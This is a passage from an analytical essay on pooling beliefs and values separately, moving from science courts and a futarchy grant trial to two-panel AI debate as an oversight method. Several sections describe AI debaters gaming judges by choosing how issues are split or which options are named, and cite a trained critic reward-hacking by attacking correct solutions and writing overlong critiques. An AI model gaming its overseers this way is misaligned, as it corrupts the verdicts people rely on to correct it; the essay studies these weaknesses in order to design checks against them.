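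Mazur wrote to all of them and asked for a list of disputed facts. Marino and Becker claimed that the fields can and probably do affect the human body, and that nobody can show the effects to be harmless. Most of the other experts called these claims vague and untestable. Marino and Becker then replaced them with a testable claim that people exposed to the field of a specified 765-kilovolt line for as little as five years would be more likely to differ from unexposed people in growth, stress, heart and nervous system function, and behaviour. The list named ways to measure each.

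Two of the four opponents found the new version specific enough to disagree with. A third thought it was still almost impossible to judge and suggested improvements, and the fourth didn't comment. The exchange also cleared up a misunderstanding. Marino and Becker had attributed to one opponent the view that such effects were impossible, and he denied ever holding it.

The experts who defended the lines then refused to take part in a science court. One called an adversarial procedure "anti-science", another feared it would give Marino's arguments undeserved credibility, and a third worried the court might contradict established bodies such as the National Academy of Sciences. The test therefore produced no verdict for officials to combine with anyone's values, and so no decision to compare with the participants' overall preferences. Mazur concluded that many technical controversies are mainly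 about political goals, but he still thought a credible report would be useful because it could influence people who hadn't taken a side.

Whether people believe the report also determines whether the officials' decision conflicts with a unanimous preference. Suppose a resident beside the planned route thinks there is an 80% chance that the line is harmful. A ratepayer in a distant city would be unaffected by any harm. Their utilities, on scales that also cover other outcomes, are:

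| | Resident | Ratepayer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful line | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Harmless line | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| No line | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.45 |

The resident values the line at 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, below her 0.3 for no line, and the ratepayer values it at 0.5, below 0.6, so both prefer no line. A science court then reports that the chance of harm is 30%. With the averaged utilities, the line scores 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.6, against 0.45 for no line, so the officials build it. If the resident accepts the court's figure, she now values the line at 0.7 and wants it, so the officials are no longer overriding a unanimous preference. If she thinks the figure is wrong, they have built a line that neither person wants.

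### Futarchy

Hanson would replace the panel of experts with a betting market. In the form of government that *Futarchy* describes, elected representatives define a measure of national welfare and oversee its measurement after the fact, while speculators bet on how policies would affect it. A proposal becomes law when the market clearly estimates that it would raise expected welfare. Hanson told the podcast Clearer Thinking that democracy combines a system for aggregating values with one for aggregating information, and that he wants to replace only the second.

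The market can estimate a policy's effect with "called-off bets". Traders buy and sell a contract that pays more the higher welfare turns out to be, but the market cancels the trades if the policy isn't adopted. The contract's price therefore estimates what welfare would be under the policy. A second contract, which the market cancels if the policy is adopted, estimates welfare without it, and the difference between the two prices is the policy's expected effect.

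Hanson prefers betting markets to giving power to experts, who might use it for their own benefit and would soon stop being the best informed. In a market, people who overrate their own knowledge lose money and eventually stop betting. He points out that racetrack odds improve on racing experts' predictions, and that markets predicted Hewlett-Packard's printer sales better than the company's official forecasts.

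If a town used futarchy to decide on the road and weighted trade and quiet equally, it would still choose the repair, even though both judges wanted the road. The market would then cancel all bets on the road's effects, so the judges would never find out which of them was right.

Optimism, an organisation that runs a network of blockchains called the Superchain, tried out part of the idea between March and June 2025. Its leaders chose to measure each project by the 84-day increase in the value of the assets users had deposited in it. Forecasters then traded with play money on how much each of 22 projects would grow by this measure if it received 100,000 of Optimism's tokens. Grants went to the five projects with the highest predictions. Optimism's usual Grants Council separately picked five from the same list.

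According to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, 430 forecasters made 5,898 trades, after the organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots. The forecasters and the council agreed on two projects. Over the 84 days, deposits in the forecasters' picks grew by about $32.5 million more than deposits in the council's picks. Most of the difference came from one project, Balancer & Beets, which the council had ranked sixth, one point short of its top five. The forecasters picked the two projects that grew most, but also the one that did worst among all the projects either group picked.

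The forecasts were poor. The predictions for the five winners add up to about $239 million, but the actual gain was about $31 million, according to a reply on Optimism's forum. Rocket Pool was predicted to gain $59 million, apparently because people confused deposits in the project with deposits of the token it issues, but it stayed at zero. Optimism suggests that traders had no reason to avoid inflated predictions because they were using play money, and that some may have been trying to win grants for particular projects.

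The comparison with the council is also disputed. A reply on behalf of council members complained that they had received little more than a list of names and had left some votes blank. Optimism answered that it had advised the council to follow its usual process. Optimism also ranked the projects by forecasters' estimates of how much each would grow with a grant, whereas Hanson's rule compares those estimates with estimates of growth without a grant, since a popular project may grow anyway. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* therefore treats whether the grants caused the growth as a separate question.

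Optimism's findings don't compare the market's choices with the projects that forecasters or token holders would have funded themselves, all things considered. The council's ranking came from different people, but it shows what the measure left out. In the discussion of Optimism's *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance*, an objector explained that the council had scored Beets low because the project used its tokens inefficiently, although its growth counted as a success for futarchy.

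If everyone in a group cares only about the official measure, they have the same utilities, so their beliefs can't covary with their utilities. Any conflict with their unanimous preference must then come from a difference between the market's forecast and their own. A national welfare index would probably be a compromise between people who want different things, such as more income or more leisure. Their beliefs about a policy could then covary with their values, as the two judges' beliefs about the road did.

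### When people's beliefs follow their values

People tend to judge evidence by whether it supports what they already think. *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* (MacCoun, 1998) describes a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord and colleagues with 24 students who favoured the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that executions deter murder and the other finding that they don't. The researchers swapped the studies' methods for half of the students. Supporters of the death penalty rated the study that found a deterrent effect more favourably, and opponents rated it less favourably, whichever method it used. Both groups ended up with more extreme views.

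This makes it likely that beliefs and values are correlated when the same people supply both, but it needn't create a gap. When an option's outcome depends on one yes-or-no fact, the covariances in the gap formula reduce to a single covariance, between how likely people think the fact is and how much better the option would be for them if it were true. How much they like the option in general doesn't affect the gap.

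Suppose a supporter gives deterrence a probability of 0.8 and values the death penalty at 0.9 if it deters and 0.6 if it doesn't. An opponent gives deterrence a probability of 0.3 and values the death penalty at 0.4 if it deters and 0.1 if it doesn't. Although they disagree about both the facts and the policy, deterrence adds 0.3 for each of them, so the pooled score equals the average of their own scores, 0.515. Biased reading of evidence also tends to divide people about the policy itself, which makes it less likely that they have a unanimous preference for pooling to contradict. Pooling is dangerous when people expect an option to bring whatever they happen to want from it, as in the road example.

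Asking experts for the facts doesn't remove this bias, because experts have it too. In a 1977 study by Michael Mahoney, specialists in behaviour modification reviewed manuscripts with identical methods but different results. They rated the methods more highly, and were more willing to publish the paper, when the results agreed with their own approach.

Winsberg (2024), in *Managing Values in Science*, objects more generally that although probabilities and values are different things, people can hardly ever separate them in practice, so nobody can hand over a list of values for someone else to use. If you ask an expert whether you have time to cross the road before a truck arrives, the expert's yes or no depends partly on how bad they think it would be for you to be hit.

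Experts can avoid that by giving a probability instead, much as the ballistics experts did. Winsberg, following the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, replies that no rule for turning evidence into a probability is objectively correct, so choosing which probability to recommend is also a decision that involves values. Mazur counts values as harmless if they could not change the decision, and this test helps to show when these values matter. In Denver, a little caution in the ratings would probably not have changed the decision, because the new bullet beat the old one on every criterion.

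In a closer case, an expert's hidden caution could decide the outcome. Suppose an expert thinks a bullet has a 10% chance of seriously injuring someone but reports 20% to be on the safe side. The council has already given injuries a high weight because it worries about them too. Its formula then subtracts twice as much for injuries as the council intended, and the council can't discover this unless it asks how the expert arrived at 20%.

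## What follows for an AI debate with one panel for facts and another for values?

A council can ask its expert how he arrived at 20% and decide whether the answer makes sense. That is harder if the expert is an AI system that knows far more than the people questioning it. AI debate is a proposal for overseeing such systems. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a less knowledgeable judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides which wins.

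*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the basic game. Two AI systems see a question and each gives an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and then a judge picks the winner. Training is zero-sum and rewards each system for winning. The method relies on the hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, a system does best by telling the truth, because its opponent would expose a lie, and the judge only has to assess the point the debate ends on.

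"AI safety via debate" uses the example of choosing where to go on vacation. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that your passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second that an expedited one takes only two weeks. When the passport will arrive is a question of fact, and how much warmth matters is a question of value. If a single judge answers both, there is nothing to pool, so pooling can't cause a conflict with unanimous preference. That conflict becomes possible when there are several judges and their probabilities and utilities are pooled separately.

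### Where value questions stand in debate research

Researchers had value questions in mind from the start. OpenAI's announcement of the original proposal, *AI safety via debate* (2018), calls for tests on value-laden questions where people's biases play a role. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) lists "which of two immigration policies is more socially beneficial" among the questions debate could address. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* adds that problems with the human judges may only appear when people discuss such questions in realistic conditions.

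Later work has mostly avoided value judgements. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline how a developer could argue that an AI system doing research inside an AI company is safe. Their sketch, from the UK AI Security Institute, excludes value judgements and covers conceptual and empirical questions about AI research, where they expect moral and emotional biases to cause fewer errors. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model through debate on mathematics problems. They count value judgements among the tasks that most need this kind of oversight, but warn that debate may work differently on them because a judge has no objective truth to check a persuasive argument against. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judge whether factual claims are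 true or false.

The experiments on subjective questions use language models instead of human judges. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that the judge's prior beliefs played a significant role, but its design can't measure whether the judge was right. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), models debate who is at fault, and the researchers classify the values each model cites.

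A search in October 2026 found no published debate design or experiment in which one panel settles the facts and another supplies the value weights. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) says that existing debate experiments use one judge per debate. Its own panels have several judges, but they all judge the same factual claims. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) notes that current oversight methods assume a single person can judge each part of a problem clearly and correctly, although experts are likely to disagree about some parts.

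The closest design comes from outside debate, in *Chain of Alignment* (2024). The public gives its views on a list of objectives, and human experts judge how far each possible response would advance each objective. The experts are there because members of the public can't always predict what an AI system's response will lead to, for instance when a user has a mental health problem. Averaging everyone's direct ratings of the responses would respect unanimous preferences, but it would also rely on the public's forecasts.

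### How a two-panel debate would work

Suppose two AI systems are debating whether the town should build the new road or repair the old one. With two panels, the debate could run as follows:

1. One system proposes the road and the other the repair, and they agree on what could happen: drivers come into town (event E) or go around it.
2. They argue about E in front of the facts panel. Each facts judge gives a probability, and the organisers pool the answers.
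3. They argue about how good trade, quiet and a repaired road would be in front of the values panel. Each values judge gives utilities, and the organisers pool those too.
4. The system whose option has the higher expected utility on the pooled numbers wins.

The result is also a training signal, so an override affects later decisions too. If the repair keeps winning, the systems learn to recommend options like it, even when every judge would have chosen the road. Irving and colleagues expected that people wouldn't have time to judge every debate, so they suggested training a model to predict people's verdicts. That model would learn to reproduce the overrides too.

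### The same judges on both panels

If the same judges supply the probabilities and the utilities, the theorems apply directly. The organisers of AI debates need a rule that works for thousands of questions, whatever the judges think about each one, so they can't object, as a town council might, that they have only one set of members. Unless the rule always adopts one judge's beliefs, it will override a unanimous preference in some cases.

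Choosing new weights for each question usually won't help either. A compromise over four states and five consequences generally needs more than nine members, by the count of equations in Mongin's working paper. The largest panels Carro and colleagues tested had seven members.

This design has the advantage that the organisers know what each judge believes and wants. They can therefore work out each judge's expected utility for every option and see when they are about to override a preference that all the judges share.

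### Different judges on each panel

Now suppose that nobody sits on both panels. The values judges' opinions about E then have no effect on the result. If they all give E a probability of 0.8 and the facts panel gives it 0.5, the group uses 0.5. If the values judges are the group's members, this breaks the condition that the group must adopt any probabilities on which its members all agree. Without that condition, Hylland and Zeckhauser's theorem does not imply that one values judge must dictate the group's beliefs.

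But the group can still go against the values judges' unanimous preferences, for the same reason as in the earlier proof. Suppose every values judge wants trade and gives E a probability of 0.8. They all prefer the road to a roulette wheel that gives a 60% chance of trade and a 40% chance of quiet. The group, using the facts panel's probability of 0.5, prefers the wheel. Such a wheel exists whenever the values judges agree on a probability that differs from the facts panel's.

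The theorem applies again in full if we also count the facts judges' wishes. The group then consists of everyone on both panels, and if all of them give E the same probability, so does the group. In the smallest case, with only Judge 1 on facts and only Judge 2 on values, the road scored 0.2 and the repair 0.6, although both judges wanted the road. There is a good case for not counting the facts judges' wishes, since these judges are there to provide information and, like Nehring's trustees, have no stake of their own.

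With separate panels, whenever the group overrides a unanimous preference of the values panel, at least one of that panel's judges would change their mind if they accepted the facts panel's forecast. This follows from Harsanyi's theorem. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) discusses the argument that the theorem gives AI systems reason to maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities, and notes that it requires everyone to have common beliefs. The theorem applies here because the group calculates as if the values judges all shared the facts panel's beliefs.

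The organisers can't see this happening, though, because they never ask the values judges for probabilities or the facts judges for utilities. They therefore don't know any judge's overall preferences.

### Panels that share some judges

When the panels overlap, the result depends on whether every facts judge also has a say on values. If they all do, the group's probabilities are an average of some of the values judges' probabilities. The group therefore adopts any probability on which the values judges all agree, and the theorem applies in full.

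One outside expert on the facts panel is enough to change this, though the effect may be small. Suppose the values judges all give E a probability of 0.8 and an outsider with 10% of the weight gives it 0.5. The group's probability is then 0.77. The group can override the judges' shared preference for the road over a wheel only if the wheel's chance of trade is between 77% and 80%, and in that range the judges are nearly indifferent between the two. Adding the outsider doesn't prevent overrides that come from covariance, when the judges who expect an outcome are also the ones who want it.

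A judge who sits on both panels also has a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the pooled utilities are 0.7 for trade, 0.3 for quiet and 0.6 for the repair, so the road wins only if E is more than 75% likely. If hers is the only forecast, a judge who wants trade and believes E is 70% likely could get the road by reporting 80%. She couldn't change the forecast if she sat only on the values panel. Separate panels don't remove the temptation entirely, since facts judges may have preferences that nobody has asked about.

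### Overriding opposed judges and like-minded judges

The group can override two values judges in two cases that have very different justifications, even though the judges' overall scores look the same in both. In the first case, the judges are the original two, who want opposite things. In the second, both judges expect trade and want it.

| | Opposed judges | Like-minded judges |
|---|---|---|
| Judge 1's probability of E | 0.8 | 0.8 |
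| Judge 2's probability of E | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Judge 1's utilities for trade and quiet | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Judge 2's utilities for trade and quiet | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Each judge's own score for the road | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Each judge's own score for the repair | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Facts panel's probability of E | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Group's score for the road | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Group's score for the repair | 0.6 | 0.6 |

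The opposed judges' unanimity is spurious, because no shared forecast would make both of them want the road. As before, the road scores 0.5 and loses, whatever the facts panel finds.

The like-minded judges' unanimity is genuine, and only the facts panel's forecast prevents them from getting the road, which they would get if it were above 0.6. Overriding them is justified only if the panel is a good deal more reliable than they are. Suppose that either the panel's 0.5 or the judges' 0.8 is the right probability, and that the panel has a chance k of being right. The road is then worth 0.5k + 0.8(1 − k), which is less than the repair's 0.6 only if k is more than two thirds. The threshold is above one half because choosing the repair when the panel is wrong leaves the judges 0.2 worse off, while building the road when they are wrong leaves them only 0.1 worse off.

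Some evidence suggests that reading a debate makes people better informed. Carro and colleagues asked non-experts to choose between a true and a false statement about a scientific or technological development, and arranged for about half of them to start with a mistaken view of the general topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When the researchers grouped people's answers and weighted each vote by the person's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. A facts panel that has read the debate therefore probably has a modest advantage over values judges who haven't, but the values judges could gain the same advantage by reading it too. AI judges are a riskier choice for the facts panel. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9% after debates, though that drop could be due to chance.

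Real panels will often be between these two cases. Suppose Judge 1 gives E a probability of 0.9, with utilities of 1 for trade and 0 for quiet. Judge 2 gives E a probability of 0.5, with utilities of 0.8 for trade and 0.6 for quiet, on a scale that also covers other outcomes. Both value the repair at 0.65. Judge 1 scores the road at 0.9 and Judge 2 at 0.7, so both prefer it to the repair. If the facts panel gives E a probability of 0.5 and the values panel averages the judges' utilities, the road scores 0.6 and loses to the repair.

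We can separate the causes by splitting the gap, which is the judges' average score for an option minus its pooled score. The gap is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 for the road and zero for the repair. Pooling the judges' own probabilities would have given E a probability of 0.7 and the road a score of 0.72, so 0.08 of the road's gap comes from the covariance between the judges' beliefs and values. The other 0.12 comes from replacing their average forecast of 0.7 with the facts panel's 0.5. The judges prefer the road by 0.15 on average, so neither part alone would have reversed the result. For the opposed judges, the whole gap of 0.3 comes from covariance, and for the like-minded judges, it all comes from the change of forecast.

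### What a debater could gain from the way an issue is split

Nobody seems to have tested how AI systems would behave in a two-panel debate, so what follows is inferred from the arithmetic. They would probably look for weaknesses in the setup. Kenton and colleagues told a critic to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack them because its reward was higher when the judge ruled against the solution. Without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing long critiques, which the judge tended to favour.

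Debaters have a lot of influence over how an issue is divided, because dividing issues is central to debate. As OpenAI describes it, a debate can move to simpler and simpler factual disputes until it reaches one that a person can judge directly. In a two-panel debate, what the values judges rate depends on how far the debaters have divided the issue.

Suppose the debaters ask the opposed judges how good a new road would be. Each judge thinks of the outcome they expect and answers 0.8, so the road beats the repair by 0.8 to 0.6. If the debater who favours the repair gets the road divided into trade and quiet, the road scores 0.5 and loses. But the other debater can then divide the repair by whether the old road keeps its bus route or loses it. Judge 1 gives the buses an 80% chance of staying, and values keeping them at 0.7 and losing them at 0.2. Judge 2 gives them a 20% chance of staying,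 and values keeping them at 0.2 and losing them at 0.7. Each judge still scores the repair at 0.6, but its pooled score is now 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.45, which is below the road's 0.5.

| What the values judges rate | Road | Repair | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road and repair as wholes | 0.8 | 0.6 | Road |
| Trade, quiet and repair | 0.5 | 0.6 | Repair |
| Trade, quiet, buses stay, buses leave | 0.5 | 0.45 | Road |

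The judges' opinions are the same in all three rows, so whoever decides where to stop dividing decides the outcome. Neither debater has said anything false, so the hypothesis that lies are easy to refute gives no protection here.

How the facts are divided into questions also matters. Nehring's two investors each gave their investment a 9% chance of success, but pooling their views on the two events separately gave 25%. A debater who wanted the investment approved would ask the facts panel about each event separately.

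In the protocol that Buhl and colleagues have in mind, one system chooses the smaller claims that support an answer and the other assigns probabilities to them. They warn that a debater could define the same term differently in different claims without being penalized, a problem they call gerrymandering and list as unsolved. Two panels would make this easier to exploit. The facts panel might count any car that enters the town as "coming into town", while the values panel imagines drivers who stop and shop. If neither panel sees the other's debate, nobody could notice the mismatch.

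The organisers could reduce the problem by fixing the list of states and consequences and its wording before the debate begins, as Mazur's referee did for factual claims. They could also ask each values judge whether learning a particular fact would change their rating of a consequence. If it would, the rating depends partly on a forecast. No list can pass this test perfectly, because what happens after every consequence is uncertain.

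### What a debater could gain from the choice of options

In the original game, the debaters name the answers that the judge compares. Irving and colleagues argue that this leads to the best answer, because if one debater opens with a poor answer, the other can win by naming a better one. With separate pooling, "better" means a higher pooled score. A debater who opens with the road therefore loses to one who replies with the repair, even if every judge on both panels prefers the road.

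Adding a third option doesn't change the pooled scores of the other two if the utility scale stays the same. But if the organisers rescale each judge's utilities to run from 0 to 1, an option that nobody would choose can change the outcome by stretching one judge's scale, as the evacuation of the riverbank did for Marta. If the facts panel gives E a probability of 0.1, the road still scores 0.5 with the opposed judges' utilities and loses to the repair.

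The debater defending the road now proposes closing the old road and building nothing. Judge 2 thinks this is no worse than trade, which is already at 0 on his scale, so his utilities stay the same. Judge 1 thinks it is as far below quiet as quiet is below trade, so on her new scale quiet rises from 0 to 0.5 and the repair from 0.6 to 0.8. The pooled utilities are now 0.5 for trade, 0.75 for quiet and 0.7 for the repair. The road scores 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.725, which beats the repair.

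Learning value weights from comparisons creates a similar opening. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, in an idealised case, the usual way of training a language model on people's pairwise choices ranks answers by their Borda scores. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a random person prefers it to a random alternative, so adding near-duplicates of an answer can change the scores.

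The opposed judges rank trade, repair and quiet in opposite orders, so each outcome has a Borda score of ½. Suppose a debater adds "trade, but with slightly noisier deliveries", which both judges think is a little worse than trade. Both judges now rank trade above the new outcome, and one judge ranks it above the other two, so its score rises to ⅔ while repair and quiet stay at ½. The road then beats the repair unless E is impossible, even though the judges' views about trade, repair and quiet haven't changed.

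### Checking for overrides

The organisers can find these conflicts by asking every judge on both panels for probabilities, utilities and an overall ranking of the options. This wouldn't add much to what experiments already do. Carro and colleagues asked people for a choice and a confidence rating before and after each debate, and the judges of controversial claims also wrote a justification. The utilities and the overall ranking would be new. The check could then go as follows:

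1. Compare each judge's overall ranking with the one that their own numbers imply. If they differ, the judge may care about something that isn't on the list of consequences. Optimism's measure of growth, for instance, left out the inefficient use of tokens that its council had marked down.
2. List every pair of options where all the values judges prefer one and the pooled numbers favour the other. Mark the cases where the facts judges share the preference.
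3. Split each gap into the part due to covariance and the part due to the facts panel's forecast, as for the judges above.
4. Work out whether any shared forecast would make all the values judges prefer the option that lost.

For the three pairs of judges, the check would find the following.

| | Opposed | Like-minded | In between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the gap due to covariance | 0.3 | 0 | 0.08 |
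| Part due to the facts panel's forecast | 0 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| Forecasts of E at which both want the road | None | Above 0.6 | Above 0.65 |

The overall ranking needs to be a separate question, because it's the only evidence that the numbers reflect what a judge wants. Written reasons are useful but hard to sort. In the study of moral debates, judges labeled each explanation with up to five values and typically agreed on three or four.

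Strict unanimity is also a fragile test for a larger panel, because one dissenter among seven would remove a case from the list even if the other six had strong preferences. It would be sensible to list near-unanimous cases too, and to ignore margins smaller than the difference between a judge's answers to the same question asked twice.

### Responding to an override

For opposed judges, the organisers can keep the pooled choice and tell the judges that no shared forecast would have made them all want the other option. Mongin's argument supports not treating their agreement on that option as a reason to choose it. Under Nehring's distinction, this response suits judges who decide for other people better than judges who decide about their own affairs.

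If the judges are like-minded, the values judges should next see the facts panel's forecast and its reasons, and the facts panel should hear why the values judges disagree, since people who use the old road every day may know something about its drivers. If the values judges accept the forecast, the conflict ends. If they still reject it, the organisers have to decide whom to trust, and the facts panel's confidence may help. Across Carro and colleagues' debate and group discussion conditions, people were right 61.3% of the time after reading a debate, but 74% when their confidence was at least 75 out of 100. The organisers could let the facts panel overrule the values judges' shared forecast only when the panel is confident, though most of its judgements would not qualify.

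Reversing the pooled ranking wherever it overrides a unanimous preference can produce a cycle. Suppose a third option is a grant to shopkeepers, worth 0.9 to Judge 1 and 0.2 to Judge 2, and so 0.55 to the group. The repair beats the grant by 0.6 to 0.55, and the grant beats the road by 0.55 to 0.5. The judges disagree about both comparisons, so neither is reversed. But both judges prefer the road to the repair, so the corrected ranking puts the road above the repair. Whichever option the first debater names, the second can name one that beats it. Training would reward the system that answers second, and neither system could learn which option is best, because the corrected ranking has no best option.

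A group that wants to follow unanimous preferences should therefore rank the options by the average of the judges' own expected utilities. The facts panel then loses its special role on that question, just as the hydrologist would in the river town example.

The organisers can also return no verdict and leave the question to whoever has the authority to decide it. The protocol that Buhl and colleagues describe already gives no answer when small changes in the probabilities would change the result. During training, neither system would receive a reward for that debate, so they wouldn't learn from a verdict that the judges reject. But they would get less training on the questions where people's beliefs and values differ most. If a model is going to predict the judges' verdicts, then before training it the organisers need to run the check on the debates that people judged, because afterwards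 there will be no judges to ask.

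## Does AI debate bring judges close enough together to remove the conflict?

Judges read the arguments before they give their numbers, so an AI debate may change what they believe. If it left every judge with the same probabilities, Harsanyi's guarantee would hold again, and the pooled numbers could never go against a preference that all the judges shared. But researchers have mostly measured how often judges are right after a debate, which can increase even if the judges don't agree more often.

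### How close is close enough?

The judges don't need to agree exactly for the conflict to disappear. Suppose a debate about event E moves the two original judges' probabilities towards the middle by equal amounts. Their values stay the same, so each still scores the repair at 0.6.

| Judge 1's and Judge 2's probability of E | Each judge's score for the road | Group's score for the road | Road's gap | Both judges prefer |
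|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Road |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Road |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | Neither (a tie) |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.05 | Repair |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Repair |

The road's gap is half the difference between the judges' probabilities. Once Judge 1 gives E a probability below 0.6 and Judge 2 gives it one above 0.4, both prefer the repair, which ends the conflict even though their probabilities may still differ by almost 0.2. The group chooses the repair in every row, so the debate changes the judges' preferences but not the group's decision.

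A different alternative could bring the conflict back. If the judges' probabilities were 0.55 and 0.45 and a repair were worth 0.52 to each of them, both would still prefer the road, but the group would reject it. The conflict arises whenever both judges value the alternative at the same number between 0.5 and Judge 1's probability. That range shrinks from 0.3 wide at the start to 0.05 in the fourth row. Convergence therefore makes overrides rarer and smaller, but Mongin's theorem applies until the probabilities are identical.

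The conflict can also disappear when only one judge moves. If Judge 1 stays at 0.8 and Judge 2 goes from 0.2 to 0.45, Judge 2 scores the road at 0.55 and switches to the repair. Their probabilities are still 0.35 apart, but they no longer both prefer the road, so the group overrules only Judge 1.

Evidence that both judges interpret the same way would produce this uneven movement. Suppose the debaters bring up a traffic survey that both judges think is three times as likely if E is true. Judge 1's odds rise from 4 to 1 to 12 to 1, a probability of 0.92. Judge 2's rise from 1 to 4 to 3 to 4, a probability of 0.43, so he now prefers the repair by 0.6 to 0.57. Evidence stronger than 2⅔ to 1, in either direction, would end their agreement on the road. But evidence they interpret the same way never makes them agree about E, because Judge 1's odds remain 16 times Judge 2's, and their probabilities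 get close only when both are nearly certain.

A debate can move the judges to the middle if each has evidence the other lacks. For example, both might have started at even odds before Judge 1 saw a survey that favoured E by 4 to 1 and Judge 2 saw one that counted against E by 4 to 1. A debate that brought out both surveys would move both judges to 0.5, and both would then prefer the repair. In that case the pooled numbers were right before the debate began. If the judges started from different probabilities and have seen the same surveys, a debate has no unshared evidence of this kind to bring out.

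### What debates do to people's beliefs

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* recruited judges for their opposing beliefs. From 650 candidates, the researchers chose 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. All 68 judged claims that experts had checked against journal articles. In the debates, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, and the judge could question either. For comparison, the same people took part in "consultancy", in which a single AI argued for an answer that was right half the time. Each format had 448 sessions.

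Debate raised accuracy from 64.2% to 71.1% for the mainstream judges and from 62.0% to 69.0% for the sceptics. Consultancy left accuracy about the same overall and lowered it among mainstream judges. The two groups were almost equally accurate both before and after the debates, so these figures can't show whether their opinions came closer together. Groups that are right 71% and 69% of the time could agree on anywhere from 40% to 98% of the claims. The researchers report agreement rates between people and AI judges that saw the same arguments (about 68% after debates), but not between mainstream judges and sceptics.

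Confident judges were also harder to correct. Among judges who began with the wrong answer, debate changed the minds of 62% with low confidence, 50% with moderate confidence and 33% with high confidence. This trend is tentative because the significance tests compare debate with consultancy, not the confidence groups with one another. If it holds, it would matter for separate pooling, because the largest gaps arise when judges hold strong and opposite beliefs.

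Carro and colleagues provide better evidence of convergence. They called participants "grounded" if they started with the right view of the general topic, for instance that people have built supersonic aircraft, and called the others "erroneous".

| | Grounded (47 people) | Erroneous (45 people) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the true statement before the debate | 61.7% | 20.0% | 41.7 points |
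| Chose the true statement after the debate | 70.2% | 44.4% | 25.8 points |
| Average confidence before | 55 | 61 | |
| Average confidence after | 66 | 70 | |

The groups ended up closer together because the erroneous judges improved more. The change isn't statistically significant for either group by itself, and Carro and colleagues treat the pattern as descriptive. Of the 92 judges, 69 kept their answers, 19 switched from the false statement to the true one, and 4 switched the other way. Confidence rose in both groups, so judges who still disagreed after the debate may have held their opposing views more firmly. That would widen the gap between their probabilities even as fewer people disagreed.

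Carro and colleagues report accuracy, changes of answer and confidence for their human judges, but not how often the judges agreed with one another. The accuracy figures allow a rough estimate. If two of the 92 judges had seen the same pair of statements, and all the statements were equally hard, they would have chosen the same one slightly more than half the time, both before and after the debate. Overall accuracy rose from 41% to 58%, but the estimated agreement hardly changed, because with two possible answers it depends only on how far accuracy is from 50%, and both figures are about equally far from it.

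Group discussion didn't help either. In another condition, two to four people read a debate and then discussed it online. The discussion lowered the grounded judges' accuracy by 1.3 points and did not change the erroneous judges' accuracy, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

Neither experiment asked people what they wanted, though disagreement about the facts causes a gap only among people who also want different things. Few people have much at stake in whether astronomers have photographed a black hole, which was one of Carro and colleagues' topics. They explain that accuracy is hard to measure on questions where people have strong prior beliefs, because those questions often lack an agreed answer. Measuring agreement doesn't require one, so organisers could ask both judges for the probability of E before and after a debate, long before anyone knows how the drivers will behave.

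### What debates do to AI judges

Some AI judges moved further apart after seeing debates. Carro and colleagues gave models either a correct or a mistaken general belief in their instructions before showing them the debates. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% for judges given the correct belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% for those given the mistaken one. When judges were asked about a related claim instead of the one debated, the gap between the groups grew from 74 to 91 points. The students who read mixed evidence about the death penalty also came away with more extreme views.

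Other models responded differently. Debate raised the accuracy of erroneous judges from 3.5% to 20.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but lowered it from 16.7% to 5.6% with GPT-5.2. Carro and colleagues instructed each model to answer from its assigned point of view, but also to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. They acknowledge that the results may therefore partly reflect how each model handles conflicting instructions.

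In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal study why debate helps some AI judges and not others. A strong model wrote a program or solved a grid puzzle, a second copy of it criticised the answer, and a weaker model decided whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, the judge heard only from the model defending its own answer. The researchers tried five pairs of models and scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Debate improved the score by 14 to 16 points in three pairs and made almost no difference in the other two.

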